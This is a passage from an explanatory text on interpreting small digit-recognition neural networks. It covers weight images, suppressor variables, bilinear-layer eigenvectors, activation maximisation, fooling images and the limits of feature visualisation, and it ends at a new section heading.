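Suppose pixel 1 contains a signal plus a disturbance, s + d, and pixel 2 contains only the disturbance, d. The weights (1, −1) then give (s + d) − d = s, which recovers the signal. The two weights have equal magnitude, but pixel 2 contains none of the signal and serves only to cancel the disturbance in pixel 1.

In images of digits, pixel 1 might receive ink from the middle of an 8 or from any thick pen, while pixel 2, next to it, receives ink only from thick pens. A unit could detect the middle of an 8 by subtracting pixel 2 from pixel 1. Pixel 2 would then have a negative weight even though it is just as likely to contain ink in an 8 as in any other digit, so someone looking at the weight image might wrongly conclude that 8s tend to be blank there.

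*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) calls such an input a suppressor variable. It is statistically related to an input that is informative about the answer, but is not informative about the answer itself. The paper's examples from image classification include lighting, weather and objects that block the view of the thing to be classified.

A suppressor can have the largest weight. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, two classes differ in their average value on channel 1 but not on channel 2. Channel 1 alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the class, and channel 2 alone has 0.04. The best linear classifier gives channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1 and reaches a correlation of 0.92. Channel 2 gets the large weight because its random variation is correlated with that of channel 1, so the classifier can use it to remove some of the noise from channel 1.

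Haufe and colleagues distinguish the weights, which they call a filter, from the pattern, which shows how strongly the extracted signal appears in each input. For a single unit, the pattern is proportional to the covariance between each pixel and the unit's weighted sum. In the two-pixel example, the weighted sum is s. Its covariance with pixel 1 is the variance of s, and its covariance with pixel 2 is zero, so the pattern is proportional to (1, 0). For a real first-layer unit, a program can compute these covariances over the training images and display them as a second image. Haufe and colleagues show that filter weights can be interpreted directly only if the inputs are uncorrelated, but neighbouring pixels in a digit are strongly correlated.

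The weight image still correctly describes the unit's arithmetic, since adding ink at pixel 2 lowers the unit's activation. The pattern shows where the signal appears in the data, and understanding how the unit works on digits requires both pictures. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) argues that the disturbance largely determines the direction of a linear model's weights, because the weights have to cancel it. According to *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025), suppressors also cause problems for common methods of explaining nonlinear models.

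The distinction between filter and pattern also matters when removing a concept from a layer's activations, which *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) discusses. Removing the filter direction disables one detector, but another linear detector can still recover the concept. No linear detector can recover it once the pattern direction is removed.

### First-layer filters that act as thresholds

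A weight image also leaves out the unit's bias, which can completely change what the unit does. Madry and colleagues found a clear example in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), which studied adversarial training. This method alters each training image to increase the network's loss as much as possible, changing no pixel by more than a fixed amount ε, and then trains the network on the altered images. They compared the weights of an ordinary convolutional network with those of two adversarially trained ones that had started from different random weights.

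In the first layer of the ordinary network, none of the 32 filters stood out from the rest. The adversarially trained networks used only three of their 32 filters, and each of the three had a single weight that wasn't zero. The weight image of such a filter is one coloured square on a blank grid. The filter multiplies one pixel at a time by a number α, and with a bias of −β its activation is

ReLU(αx − β)

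Any pixel below the threshold β/α gives an activation of zero. If α is 1, β is 0.5 and ε is 0.3, an attacker can raise a background pixel from 0.1 to 0.4 without changing the activation. The protection is partial, because lowering a white pixel from 1 to 0.7 still reduces the activation from 0.5 to 0.2. With a bias of zero, the weight image would look the same, but every change an attacker made would alter the activation.

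The second layer receives three copies of the digit, each thresholded at a different level, and only the weights attached to those copies matter. In both adversarially trained networks, the output biases varied much more between digits than in the ordinary network, and they varied in a similar way. Madry and colleagues suggest that the networks became less likely to predict some digits because those digits are easier to fake.

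They then built these features into networks by hand, without adversarial training, but an attack fooled those networks on every test image. The adversarially trained networks do contain thresholds, and it is easy to see how they help, but the thresholds alone don't explain those networks' resistance to attack.

### Why the picture fails in deeper layers

The weights of a unit in the second hidden layer apply to first-layer activations, which have no natural arrangement as an image. Adding up the first-layer weight images, each multiplied by the second-layer unit's weight for it, gives an approximate image for the unit. The result would be exact if the first layer had no ReLU.

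ReLU can make the combined picture badly wrong. Suppose an image has two pixels, and the first layer has unit C with weights (1, −1) and unit D with weights (−1, 1). A second-layer unit adds their activations. The combined picture is

(1, −1) + (−1, 1) = (0, 0)

which is blank and suggests that the unit ignores both pixels. In fact, it computes

ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) = |x₁ − x₂|

so it responds whenever the two pixels differ. It is a contrast detector, and adding the weight images has erased the contrast.

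A program can correct the picture for one image by including only the first-layer units that are active for that image. For the image (1, 0), only C is active, and the picture is (1, −1). For (0, 1), only D is active, and the picture is (−1, 1). Each picture is wrong for the other image. A layer of 16 ReLU units can have up to 2¹⁶, or 65,536, combinations of active and inactive units, each with its own picture.

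Weights are harder to show as images in a convolutional network, where a second-layer filter that covers all six pooled maps has six separate 5 by 5 grids of weights. Max pooling also selects different positions for different drawings, and adding the first-layer filters together ignores both this selection and ReLU.

### Bilinear layers

One way around the problem is to build the network with a nonlinear step that is easier to analyse. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, use bilinear layers, which replace ReLU with multiplication. Each hidden unit has two lists of weights, w and v, and multiplies the two weighted sums:

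activation = (w·x)(v·x)

For example, if w = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1), the activation is x₁x₂, which is positive only if both pixels contain ink.

Multiplying out the two sums gives a number for every pair of pixels. A logit is a weighted sum of the hidden activations, so it has the same form:

logit = Σᵢⱼ Qᵢⱼ xᵢxⱼ

This is a quadratic form, and Q is the interaction matrix for that digit. Each entry shows how strongly the logit depends on two pixels having ink together. With 784 pixels, the matrix has 614,656 entries, too many to inspect one by one.

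Fortunately, the table can be rewritten as a set of images. Since xᵢxⱼ equals xⱼxᵢ, the two matching entries of Q can share their total equally, which makes Q symmetric. A symmetric matrix has a full set of eigenvectors, perpendicular directions that the matrix stretches or flips without turning. If u₁, u₂ and so on are the eigenvectors, each with a norm of 1, and λ₁, λ₂ and so on are their eigenvalues, the logit becomes

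logit = λ₁(u₁·x)² + λ₂(u₂·x)² + …

Each eigenvector has one number per pixel, so it can be drawn like a weight image. The size of its eigenvalue shows how strongly the eigenvector affects the logit, and the sign shows whether it raises or lowers it. No term mixes two eigenvectors, so their effects add up. The calculation uses only the weights, and the result is exactly equivalent to the original layer.

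For x₁x₂, the eigenvectors are (0.71, 0.71), with an eigenvalue of ½, and (0.71, −0.71), with an eigenvalue of −½. If both pixels are 1, the first eigenvector adds 1 to the logit and the second adds nothing. If one pixel is 1 and the other is 0, the first adds 0.25 and the second subtracts 0.25, so the logit doesn't change. The first eigenvector alone would suggest that one pixel with a value of 1 is enough to raise the logit.

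Squaring also makes the sign of an eigenvector arbitrary. An image that overlaps strongly with either the positive or the negative region produces a large effect, but overlaps with both cancel out. A single picture can therefore represent contrast. The bilinear counterpart of the ReLU contrast detector is (x₁ − x₂)², whose main eigenvector is (0.71, −0.71), whereas adding the ReLU units' weight images gave a blank.

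### Eigenvectors of a digit network

The digit networks in the bilinear study have a linear first stage, one bilinear layer and an output layer. The researchers computed the eigenvectors for each digit's logit and used the first-stage weights to convert them into pixel images. Only a small fraction of the eigenvalues were large enough to matter.

Many of the leading images show recognisable strokes. For the digit 5, the first two positive eigenvectors pick out the horizontal top stroke at different positions, and the next two pick out the bottom part. The negative eigenvectors are harder to interpret but tend to show evidence for other digits, such as an upward curve at the top right, where a 5 has a horizontal stroke. The first negative eigenvector for 4 highlights ink that would turn the 4 into a 9. Some eigenvectors, such as the second positive one for 6, resemble the whole digit.

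This somewhat supports the expectation that networks detect strokes, but the strokes appear in directions that combine many hidden units, so they don't show that any single unit detects strokes.

The images also need to be interpreted together. In the earlier paper by Pearce and colleagues, the three input images that most strongly activated the top positive eigenvector for 1 were all 4s. The top negative eigenvector responds to horizontal lines in the middle of the image, so the researchers expect it to cancel the positive eigenvector's effect on 4s. They also describe a badly drawn 5 on which the positive eigenvectors supported 5, 6 and 8 about equally. The network still answered correctly because the negative eigenvectors lowered the score of 5 least.

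The way the network was trained has a large effect on the pictures. The later paper compares several changes to training:

| Change to training | Effect on the eigenvectors |
|---|---|
| Random noise added to every pixel | More digit-like images, without the large border values |
| Weight decay | Little change to the images, but fewer important eigenvalues |
| Dropout (randomly disabling units) | Little change, and border overfitting remains |
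| Shifting digits by up to 7 pixels | Smoother images, with similar strokes repeated in several places |

Adding noise to the images means that blank border pixels are no longer always zero, so any weight on them adds random variation to the output. Training can reduce the loss by shrinking those weights. *Learning how to explain neural networks* notes that for linear models, adding Gaussian noise shrinks the weights in the same way as a standard penalty on large weights.

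Pearce and colleagues give conflicting accounts of how noise affects the number of important eigenvectors. They write in the main text that more noise reduces the number, but their measurements in an appendix show an increase. The finding that noise makes the images look more like digits doesn't depend on which account is right.

The leading images are fairly stable across training runs. The researchers compared them by cosine similarity, the cos θ of the weight-image formula, which is 1 for images that point in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. The top eigenvectors of separately trained networks had similarities between 0.8 and 0.9, depending on network size. Two lists of 784 independent random numbers would typically have a similarity within a few hundredths of zero. Smooth images of the same digit would be more similar than that by chance, but 0.8 is still high. Similarity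 was lower between networks of very different sizes. In the earlier paper, it was 0.5 to 0.6 for the top eigenvectors of networks 30 and 300 units wide, although the images could still look alike.

In the earlier paper, keeping only the ten eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues for each digit lowered the network's accuracy by less than one percentage point. This result is stronger evidence than the appearance of the images, because it shows that the retained eigenvectors can do most of the classification without the rest.

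The researchers also used the eigenvectors to design attacks. They made a mask for an eigenvector of the digit 3 and added it to test images, which lowered accuracy and made the network classify more of them as 3s. The mask didn't look like a 3, but randomly rearranging its pixels made it much less effective. For a network trained without noise, they built another mask using only border pixels that contain ink in fewer than 1% of images, and this also worked. Weights that hardly matter for ordinary digits can therefore make a network vulnerable when someone deliberately adds ink to the border. In a network trained on a secret labelling rule, the main eigenvector revealed the rule.

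### Deeper and ordinary networks

The method is less convenient for networks with several bilinear layers. Each eigenvector in the second layer has its own set of eigenvectors in the first, so a 300-unit-wide, two-layer network has up to 90,000 (300 × 300) first-layer images per digit. Pearce and colleagues found that each digit usually had one dominant positive and one dominant negative eigenvector in the second layer. For 6, the first-layer images behind the positive one showed sharp strokes specific to a 6, and those behind the negative one showed vague 6-like shapes. They suggest that the vague shapes lower the 6 score of digits that only roughly resemble a 6, while a real 6 overcomes this penalty by also matching the sharp strokes.

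*Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (2025) studies a three-layer network trained on SVHN, a set of real-world digit images, with an accuracy of about 85%. The single-layer method could not be reused directly, but linear interactions dominated the first few layers, so eigenvectors from later layers could be projected back onto the pixels to produce recognisable digits. Writing out all the interactions in a deep network at once can take too much computation, according to *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026), which instead uses smaller tables for the individual layers.

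Even in a single layer, an eigenvector may not correspond to one feature of a digit. Eigenvectors must be perpendicular, so one feature may be split between several of them. A single eigenvector can also combine different features, as when its positive and negative regions show 1s with different slants.

Most existing digit networks use ReLU and have no exact interaction matrix, but an approximate one may be good enough. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (2025) derives the best quadratic approximation to a network with one hidden layer, assuming the inputs follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. For networks trained on MNIST, these approximations explained well over 95% of the variation in the outputs. Their eigenvectors can be drawn in the same way as those of a bilinear layer. MNIST pixels are far from Gaussian, since most are close to 0 or 1. The paper recommends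 adjusting the approximation on real data where the Gaussian assumption is too restrictive.

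## The inputs a unit responds to most

A weight image shows what a first-layer unit responds to, but no single image does this for a unit deeper in an ordinary ReLU network. To learn what a deeper unit detects, people usually look for the inputs that activate it most. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, trace this approach to neuroscience in the 1950s, when Hubel and Wiesel showed a cat various images while recording from a cell in its visual cortex. The cell fired strongly for edges at particular angles.

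Researchers can visualise a unit in a digit network by finding the dataset images that activate it most, averaging all the images that activate it, or constructing a new image by activation maximisation. The results can look quite different even for the same unit.

### Three pictures of one unit

To find the top dataset images, the program runs every image through the network and displays the few that activate the unit most, often nine. These are real digits, so the unit certainly responds to them. But each digit contains much more than the part that activates the unit. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to a picture of a bird on a branch, where the viewer can't tell whether the bird or the branch activates it. The top nine may also show only one of several kinds of image that activate the unit, as with the dog-face map in Yosinski and colleagues' webcam viewer.

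*Neural Ideals and Neural Codes* averages all the images that activate a unit, however weakly, and subtracts the average of the images that leave it inactive. It does this for a network with hidden layers of 64 and 16 units. The resulting map is red where the activating images have more ink on average and blue where they have less.

A constructed image doesn't have to resemble anything in the dataset. The program adjusts the pixels until the unit's activation stops rising, so the image contains only patterns that raise the activation and remnants of the starting image.

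An invented unit shows how the three can differ. Suppose the images are digits on a seven-bar display, like those on a pocket calculator, and each bar has a brightness from 0 to 1. The unit computes

activation = ReLU(upper left + upper right + middle − lower left − ½ top − 2)

A 4 lights the upper left, upper right, middle and lower right bars, so its activation is 3 − 2 = 1. A 9 without a bottom bar lights the top bar as well, and its activation is 0.5. The other eight digits give totals below zero. The unit therefore fires for 4s and 9s only. If each digit is equally common in the dataset, the pictures have these values:

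| Bar | Weight | Top dataset image | Average of active images | Active minus inactive average | Constructed image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.375 | 0 |
| Upper left | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Upper right | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Middle | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.375 | 1 |
| Lower left | −1 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Lower right | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.125 | random |
| Bottom | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.75 | random |

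The dataset images that activate the unit most are all 4s, so a viewer might call the unit a 4 detector and miss the 9s. The average image looks like a 4 with a faint bar across the top, which reveals both digits but suggests that the unit prefers something halfway between them. The constructed image is the upper half of a 4 with random grey bars below it. It correctly shows that the lower right bar doesn't matter, but it doesn't reveal that the unit fires for exactly two digits.

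The difference map has its largest value at the bottom bar, which has a weight of zero. Six of the eight inactive digits have a bottom bar and neither active digit does, so the bar is a good sign that the unit will be off, but lighting it changes nothing. This follows from what the map measures. If p is the share of images that activate the unit, then for each pixel

covariance of pixel and on/off state = p(1 − p) × (active average − inactive average)

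The difference map is therefore proportional to a covariance, like the pattern that Haufe and colleagues distinguish from a unit's weights. It shows where images in the dataset tend to have more ink when the unit is more active, whether or not the ink causes the activity.

Averages can also look meaningful for a unit with random weights. Such a unit is still active on some digits, and the average of those digits will have blurred strokes in the middle of the grid. Subtracting the average of the digits on which the unit is inactive removes the ink that both groups share, so the difference map is better than the average alone for judging whether a unit distinguishes anything.

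### Activation maximisation step by step

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced activation maximisation because they found top dataset images hard to interpret. They did not know how many to keep for each unit, how to combine them, or which part of each image had caused the high activation. They pointed out that there was no need to limit the search to existing images. For a unit with activation h(x) on an image x, they looked for

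x* = the image that maximises h(x), among images with norm ρ

The norm must be fixed for the same reason as with weight images, and for a first-layer unit the answer is the weight image itself. For deeper units, they used this procedure:

1. Start with an image in which every pixel is a random number between 0 and 1.
2. Compute the gradient of the activation with respect to the pixels, which gives the rate at which the activation would rise if each pixel became slightly brighter.
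3. Add a small multiple of the gradient to the image.
4. Rescale the image so that its norm equals the average norm of the dataset's images.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the activation hardly rises any more.

The gradient is calculated as in training, but the weights stay fixed and the pixels change. Erhan and colleagues let pixels go below 0 and above 1 because limiting them to the normal range gave worse results. The images are therefore closer to weight images than to drawings, with negative values where ink would lower the activation.

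They also maximised the unit's total before its activation function, not the output after it. With ReLU, this choice can determine whether the search works. On a random starting image, the seven-bar unit's total averages −1.25, so its output is zero. A small change to any bar leaves the output at zero, so the output's gradient is zero and the image never changes. The total still has a useful gradient.

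Gradient ascent on the contrast detector from the discussion of weight images, |x₁ − x₂|, can be worked through by hand. The image is rescaled to a norm of 1 at the start and after each step. The starting image (0.6, 0.4) becomes (0.83, 0.55), with an activation of 0.28. Pixel 1 is brighter, so the gradient is (1, −1). Adding half the gradient gives (1.33, 0.05), which rescales to (1.00, 0.04) with an activation of 0.96. Two more steps raise the activation to 1.25 and then 1.36, as the image approaches (0.71, −0.71), where the activation is 1.41.

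If the search starts from (0.4, 0.6) instead, the gradient is (−1, 1) and the search ends at (−0.71, 0.71). The activation is again 1.41, but the image is the reverse of the first. A user who tries only one start will find only one of these two images. When different starts end in different places, Erhan and colleagues suggest showing all the results, keeping the one with the highest activation, or averaging them. Averaging is a bad choice here because the two images cancel to (0, 0).

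### What the method found in digit networks

Erhan and colleagues trained two types of network with three hidden layers. One was a deep belief network, in which each layer learns to model the probability of different patterns in the layer below. The other was a stack of denoising autoencoders, in which each layer learns to reconstruct its input from a corrupted copy. They trained these networks on 2.5 million digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, made by randomly stretching and bending MNIST digits. They trained a second set of networks on 100,000 patches, each 12 by 12 pixels, taken from natural images.

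For each unit, the researchers ran the search from nine random starts and kept the image with the highest activation. Most starts led to roughly the same image, and the final activations were similar. This surprised them, because a unit in the third layer is a complicated function of the pixels and could easily have many peaks. They concluded that either they had been consistently lucky or units in these networks tend to have one dominant peak.

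They also fed each constructed image to the other units in the layer. After adjusting for units that respond to almost everything, they found that the images mostly activated the units they were made for. This check is worth repeating on any network, because an image that activates the whole layer would be little help in understanding any one unit.

The images became more complex from layer to layer, and some in the third layer looked like what the researchers call "pseudo-digits". This fits the expectation that later layers combine simpler parts, but it is weak evidence about digit classifiers because the networks shown were trained without labels. Their layers had to model or reconstruct whole digits, which encourages preserving digit shapes in a way that training a classifier may not. The researchers report that the search also converged after training with labels and that features again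 seemed more complicated in higher layers, but they don't show those images.

The deep belief network can generate images as well as process them, so Erhan and colleagues could compare activation maximisation with averages of generated images. They held one second-layer unit at its maximum, generated many images and averaged them. The average usually looked like a digit, or like two digits superimposed, while the images from activation maximisation looked more like parts of digits. As with the seven-bar unit, the average includes ink that merely tends to accompany the feature. The researchers regard the methods as complementary. The generated images are examples in which a viewer has to find the common feature, while the image from activation maximisation shows a feature and the viewer has to work out which digits have it.

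Searches from different starting points no longer converged to the same image on natural-image patches of 20 by 20 pixels. The researchers suspected that the method had worked earlier only because MNIST digits and small patches are relatively simple. The number of pixels can't be the whole explanation, since a 20 by 20 patch has 400 pixels and a digit image has 784. Natural images vary in many more ways than centred digits do.

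Nguyen and colleagues note that searches from different random starts often produce similar images even when a unit responds to several distinct kinds of input. One remedy is to sort the training images into clusters and start each search from the average image of one cluster. For a unit that fires for 4s and 9s, one search would start from an average 4 and another from an average 9.

### Why constructed images need help

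On larger networks, the basic method tends to produce images that look like static. Zhu and Cangelosi explain in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) that the gradient often has large components at high spatial frequencies, meaning patterns that change sharply from one pixel to the next. Natural images consist mostly of lower frequencies, but the basic method does not favour them.

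Static can activate a unit strongly because small changes to many pixels add up. Suppose a first-layer unit has 784 weights, each either 0.05 or −0.05, with the signs scattered at random. Changing every pixel by 0.1 in the direction of its weight's sign raises the unit's weighted sum by 784 × 0.05 × 0.1 ≈ 3.9. A full-brightness stroke that covers 20 pixels raises it by at most 20 × 0.05 = 1. The search makes whichever changes raise the activation fastest, so it tends to produce static here.

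Researchers therefore add a regulariser, a rule that steers the search towards images with some chosen property. One way is to subtract a penalty R(x), so that the search maximises

h(x) − R(x)

If R(x) is the total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, static becomes expensive and smooth areas become cheap. Another way is to modify the image directly before each step:

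new image = blur(old image) + step size × gradient

Repeated blurring wipes out fine patterns faster than the gradient can rebuild them. Each common regulariser has a side effect that matters when the image is a digit:

| Regulariser | What it does | Possible side effect on a digit |
|---|---|---|
| Blur or total variation | Removes sharp changes between neighbouring pixels | Closes narrow gaps, such as the opening at the top of a 4 |
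| Jitter | Shifts the image at random before each step, so the pattern must work in several positions | Smears the image for a unit that needs ink in one exact place |
| Fourier parameters | Builds the image from waves and usually gives coarse waves more influence | Hides a response to fine detail |
| Learned image prior | Allows only images that a separate generator network can produce | Makes the result resemble the generator's training images |

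Zhu and Cangelosi give the Fourier version as an algorithm. It starts with random strengths for the waves. It then turns the waves into an image, applies a random shift, scaling or rotation, computes how the activation would change with each wave's strength, and adjusts the strengths, repeating these steps 1,000 times. They say that describing the image by its waves inherently suppresses high-frequency noise. This can't be the full explanation, because plain gradient ascent on equally scaled waves would take the same steps as in pixel space. The improvement has to come from something else, such as larger steps for the coarse waves or the random transformations. A later variant fixes each wave's strength at its value in a typical image and adjusts only how the waves line up.

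These rules mainly improve local texture. In Nguyen and colleagues' example, a network trained on photographs, images for "bell pepper" often contained several scattered pieces of pepper. The researchers ask whether the network had learned the whole shape of a pepper or only its shiny green skin, but point out that the scattering might also come from changing pixels individually, because this makes adding another local patch easier than arranging a complete object. The same doubt applies to an image from a digit classifier that shows three stroke ends but no complete digit.

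Methods that use a learned prior search over the inputs to a generator instead of searching over pixels directly. In Nguyen and colleagues' method, the generator turns a code of 4,096 numbers into a realistic photograph, and the search changes the code until the photograph activates the chosen unit. The images are far more realistic than those from a direct pixel search, but some of the realism comes from the generator. With a generator trained on MNIST, almost every result for a hidden unit would look like a digit, even if the unit responded to a single pixel.

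Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge in their survey that, with a powerful prior, it may be unclear whether a visible feature comes from the prior, the network or both. They have some evidence that their generator doesn't fully determine the images. When they trained a network on photographs with swapped colour channels, the constructed images also had swapped colours, although the generator had learned from ordinary photographs. The generator could also produce blurred and cut-up images. For a digit network, a simple control is to repeat the search on a copy with random weights. If the copy's units also yield neat digits, the neatness comes from the prior.

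In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) make the same objection to learned priors and propose a method without a generator. They make the activations in earlier layers resemble those that real images produce, instead of maximising the unit's activation. For a hidden unit, the real images are patches that score highly on it. In each feature map, the method sorts the activations from both images and compares those of equal rank. If three positions have activations of 9, 0 and 4 in the constructed image and 2, 5 and 1 in the real one, the targets for the constructed image are 5, 1 and 2. The 9 has to fall to 5, so repeating one strongly activating pattern everywhere can't succeed.

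This method shares a problem with top dataset images. If the real images for the 4-and-9 unit all have a vertical stroke at the lower right, matching them will tend to add that stroke to the generated image, even if the unit ignores it. Görgün and colleagues recognised the problem in photographs, where grass might appear in the image for a unit that detects birds' beaks. They reduce it by multiplying each earlier activation by an estimate of its relevance to the chosen unit, so the result depends on the quality of that estimate as well as on the network. Their experiments used networks trained on photographs, so it is unclear how well the method works on digits.

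### Static that a network classifies as a digit

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) found that a digit network can classify an image with almost 100% confidence even if no person would recognise it as a digit. They used a LeNet with ReLU that classified 99.06% of the MNIST test digits correctly. They searched for images with an evolutionary algorithm, which needs the network's outputs but not its gradients. The algorithm started with random images, repeatedly altered one at random, and kept the new version if, for any digit, the network gave it a higher probability than the best image so far.

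In one experiment, a program changed individual pixels over repeated rounds, called generations. In fewer than 50 generations, every run produced an unrecognisable image for each of the ten digits that the classifier labelled as that digit with a probability of at least 99.99%. The images looked like static.

In another set of images, a small formula calculated each pixel's brightness from its position, which tends to produce symmetrical, repeating patterns. These images contained more strokes but were still unrecognisable, and the network again classified them with 99.99% confidence. Images classified as 1 tended to have vertical bars, and those classified as 2 tended to have a horizontal bar in the lower half. The bars are a clue to how this network distinguishes these digits from the others, although a person would need much more than a bar to call something a 2.

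A probability of 99.99% does not require a large logit, because softmax depends only on the differences between the logits. A lead of about 11.4 over nine equal logits is enough, and the search could achieve it by raising one logit or by lowering the other nine. The 2014 images therefore show what makes the network choose one digit over the rest, but not necessarily what activates that digit's output unit most. For this reason, Zhu and Cangelosi maximise logits instead of probabilities.

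The static was only partly specific to one network. In a further test, the researchers evolved patterned images for two networks that differed only in their random starting weights. On average, 46% of the images made for one network received the same label from the other, and for 27% both networks gave that label a probability above 99%. So many of the images exploited something that both networks had learned from MNIST.

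Adding a "not a digit" class didn't solve the problem. Nguyen and colleagues put 6,000 of the patterned images into an eleventh class, retrained the network and ran the search again. It still found many unrecognisable images that the network classified as digits with 99.99% confidence. They repeated this for 15 rounds, and the search kept finding such images even when the new class made up a quarter of the training set.

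They hypothesise that a classifier learns only the boundaries between classes. It divides the whole space of possible images into regions, and the region it assigns to 3 may be much larger than the part that contains real 3s. An image can lie deep inside that region but far from any handwritten digit. A model that also estimated how likely an image is to occur could assign static a low probability and give the label less weight.

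The experiments concerned output units, but the same caution applies to hidden units. Searching for an image that strongly activates a unit doesn't keep the image close to handwritten digits. If the search produces static, the unit may still respond sensibly to real digits. A regulariser can replace the static with a tidy stroke, but this doesn't prove that the unit uses that stroke.

### What the maximum leaves open

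Even with better images, knowing which input a unit responds to most doesn't tell us how it responds to other inputs. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) develops this point in a set of proofs. The proofs concern a hypothetical viewer who is given the images with the highest and lowest activations, along with both values, and has to predict the activation for a new image.

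A viewer who always guesses that a new image's activation is midway between the unit's highest and lowest activations will never be wrong by more than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for neural networks in general, no way of using the two images that produce those extremes guarantees a smaller error. The viewer can't even be sure whether the new image's activation will be closer to the highest or the lowest.

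This holds even for a unit that only computes a weighted sum. Suppose two units each take three pixels as input, with no ReLU, biases of zero, and weights (4, 1, −2) and (1, 4, −2). With pixels between 0 and 1, both have their highest activation, 5, on the image (1, 1, 0) and their lowest, −2, on (0, 0, 1). But on the image (1, 0, 0), the first unit gives 4 and the second gives 1, which are on opposite sides of 1.5, the midpoint of their range.

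Erhan and colleagues' fixed norm would distinguish these two units, because their preferred inputs would then be proportional to their weights. It doesn't help with nonlinear units. Let s measure how well an image matches a preferred image, with 1 for a perfect match. The units ReLU(s) and ReLU(10s − 9) both reach their maximum of 1 on that image, but at s = 0.9 their activations are 0.9 and 0. The constructed image is the same for both units, even though the first responds to a wide range of similar digits and the second responds to almost none of them.

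The proofs concern guarantees, so they don't show that constructed images are usually misleading. A viewer who knows more about the unit can make better predictions. For example, if the viewer knows that the activation can change only slowly as the image changes, they can at least tell whether a new image's activation will be nearer the maximum or the minimum. But they can't learn this from a constructed image alone.

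Geirhos and colleagues also tested whether a real network processes constructed images the same way as natural ones. They used Inception-V1, a network trained on photographs, and constructed an image for each class's output unit. If the image for "cat" captures the features the network uses to recognise cats, it should activate much the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do.

The comparison between constructed images and photographs used a rank correlation, which compares the order of two sets of activations from highest to lowest. The results were rescaled so that 1 meant as similar as two photographs of the same class, and 0 meant as similar as photographs of different classes. Through roughly the first two thirds of the layers, the constructed images scored close to 0, so a constructed image of a cat was no more similar to a photograph of a cat than a photograph of an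 aeroplane was. The similarity rose only in the last third.

Some difference in the earliest layers is unsurprising, since a constructed image may have unusual colours or textures. Geirhos and colleagues accept this but argue that the similarity should have appeared by the middle layers, where people use constructed images to identify object parts. They conclude that the images don't explain how the network processes natural images. The evidence covers output units in one network and one way of constructing images. One could easily run the same test on a digit network by comparing a constructed 4 with real 4s and with other digits at each layer.

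### Checking against real digits

Geirhos and colleagues recommend using constructed images to form hypotheses about a unit, not to confirm them, and always combining these images with other evidence, such as the dataset images the unit responds to most. They also showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its constructed images are misleading while its behaviour on ordinary images hardly changes.

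A first check is to display the constructed image beside the top dataset images, with the unit's activation printed under each. If the constructed image shows a loop and none of the top digits contains one, the unit's behaviour on real digits needs a different explanation. If the constructed image produces a much higher activation than any real digit, which Geirhos and colleagues say is usual, it shows what the unit does under conditions that never arise in normal use.

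The top digits are also extreme cases, so it helps to include some from further down the ranking. For the seven-bar unit, the top of the list contains only 4s, and the 9s appear below them.

The viewer can then test interpretations of the pictures by editing a real digit. Removing the lower right bar from the seven-bar 4 leaves the activation at 1, but removing the upper left bar lowers it to 0. This resolves a conflict between the constructed image and the top dataset image, though a careful check would repeat the edit on several digits instead of only one.

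Geirhos and colleagues warn that someone can also manipulate a network so that its top dataset images mislead. In an ordinary digit network, the more likely problem is that MNIST lacks the informative image. No MNIST digit consists of only the upper half of a 4, so the top dataset images can't show that this half is enough to activate the seven-bar unit.

### Different images with similar activations

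A single preferred input also hides how much the image can change without affecting the unit. For a first-layer unit, the answer is exact. Adding a change d to an image x gives the weighted sum

w·(x + d) = w·x + w·d

so the activation stays the same whenever w·d is zero. This is why unit A's filter gave the same activation for a single corner pixel and a faint vertical line. In a space of 784 pixels, these changes fill 783 dimensions. The limits on pixel values rule out some changes, but a huge number remain.

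Deeper units have no such formula for their preferred input, so researchers have to search for it. In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) introduce Stretch-and-Squeeze, a method that starts from a unit's preferred input and searches for images that differ from it as much as possible while changing the unit's activation as little as possible. Like the 2014 search for unrecognisable images, it uses an evolutionary algorithm and needs no gradients.

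Tausani and colleagues applied the method to 77 output units of an adversarially trained ResNet50, a network that classifies photographs. They made ten images for each unit. The pixel difference between these images and the unit's preferred input was larger than the typical difference between two photographs. The images activated the unit 34% less on average than the preferred input did. Tausani and colleagues call this drop minor, but it is too large to say that the images excite the unit as much as its preferred input does. The most extreme rotations, shifts and size changes they tried reduced activation much more, even though these changed the pixels less.

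Making the pixels as different as possible changed mainly the images' brightness and contrast. Maximising the difference in a middle layer's activations changed texture and colour, while doing so in a late layer produced changes that included the viewpoint and the number of objects. The unit's activation held up fairly well under each kind of change, so someone who saw only the original preferred input might have mistaken its brightness, texture or viewpoint for part of what the unit detects.

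Tausani and colleagues also found such images for hidden units. However, their search uses a generator trained on natural images, so it can find only changes that the generator can produce and may miss others that would barely affect the unit's activation. A digit network is small enough to search without a generator. A program could start from a real 4 and change the pixels as much as possible while keeping a hidden unit's activation within, say, 5% of its original value. If the opening at the top of the 4 closed without affecting the activation, the unit would not be using that gap to tell 4s from 9s.

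## Single units and combinations of units

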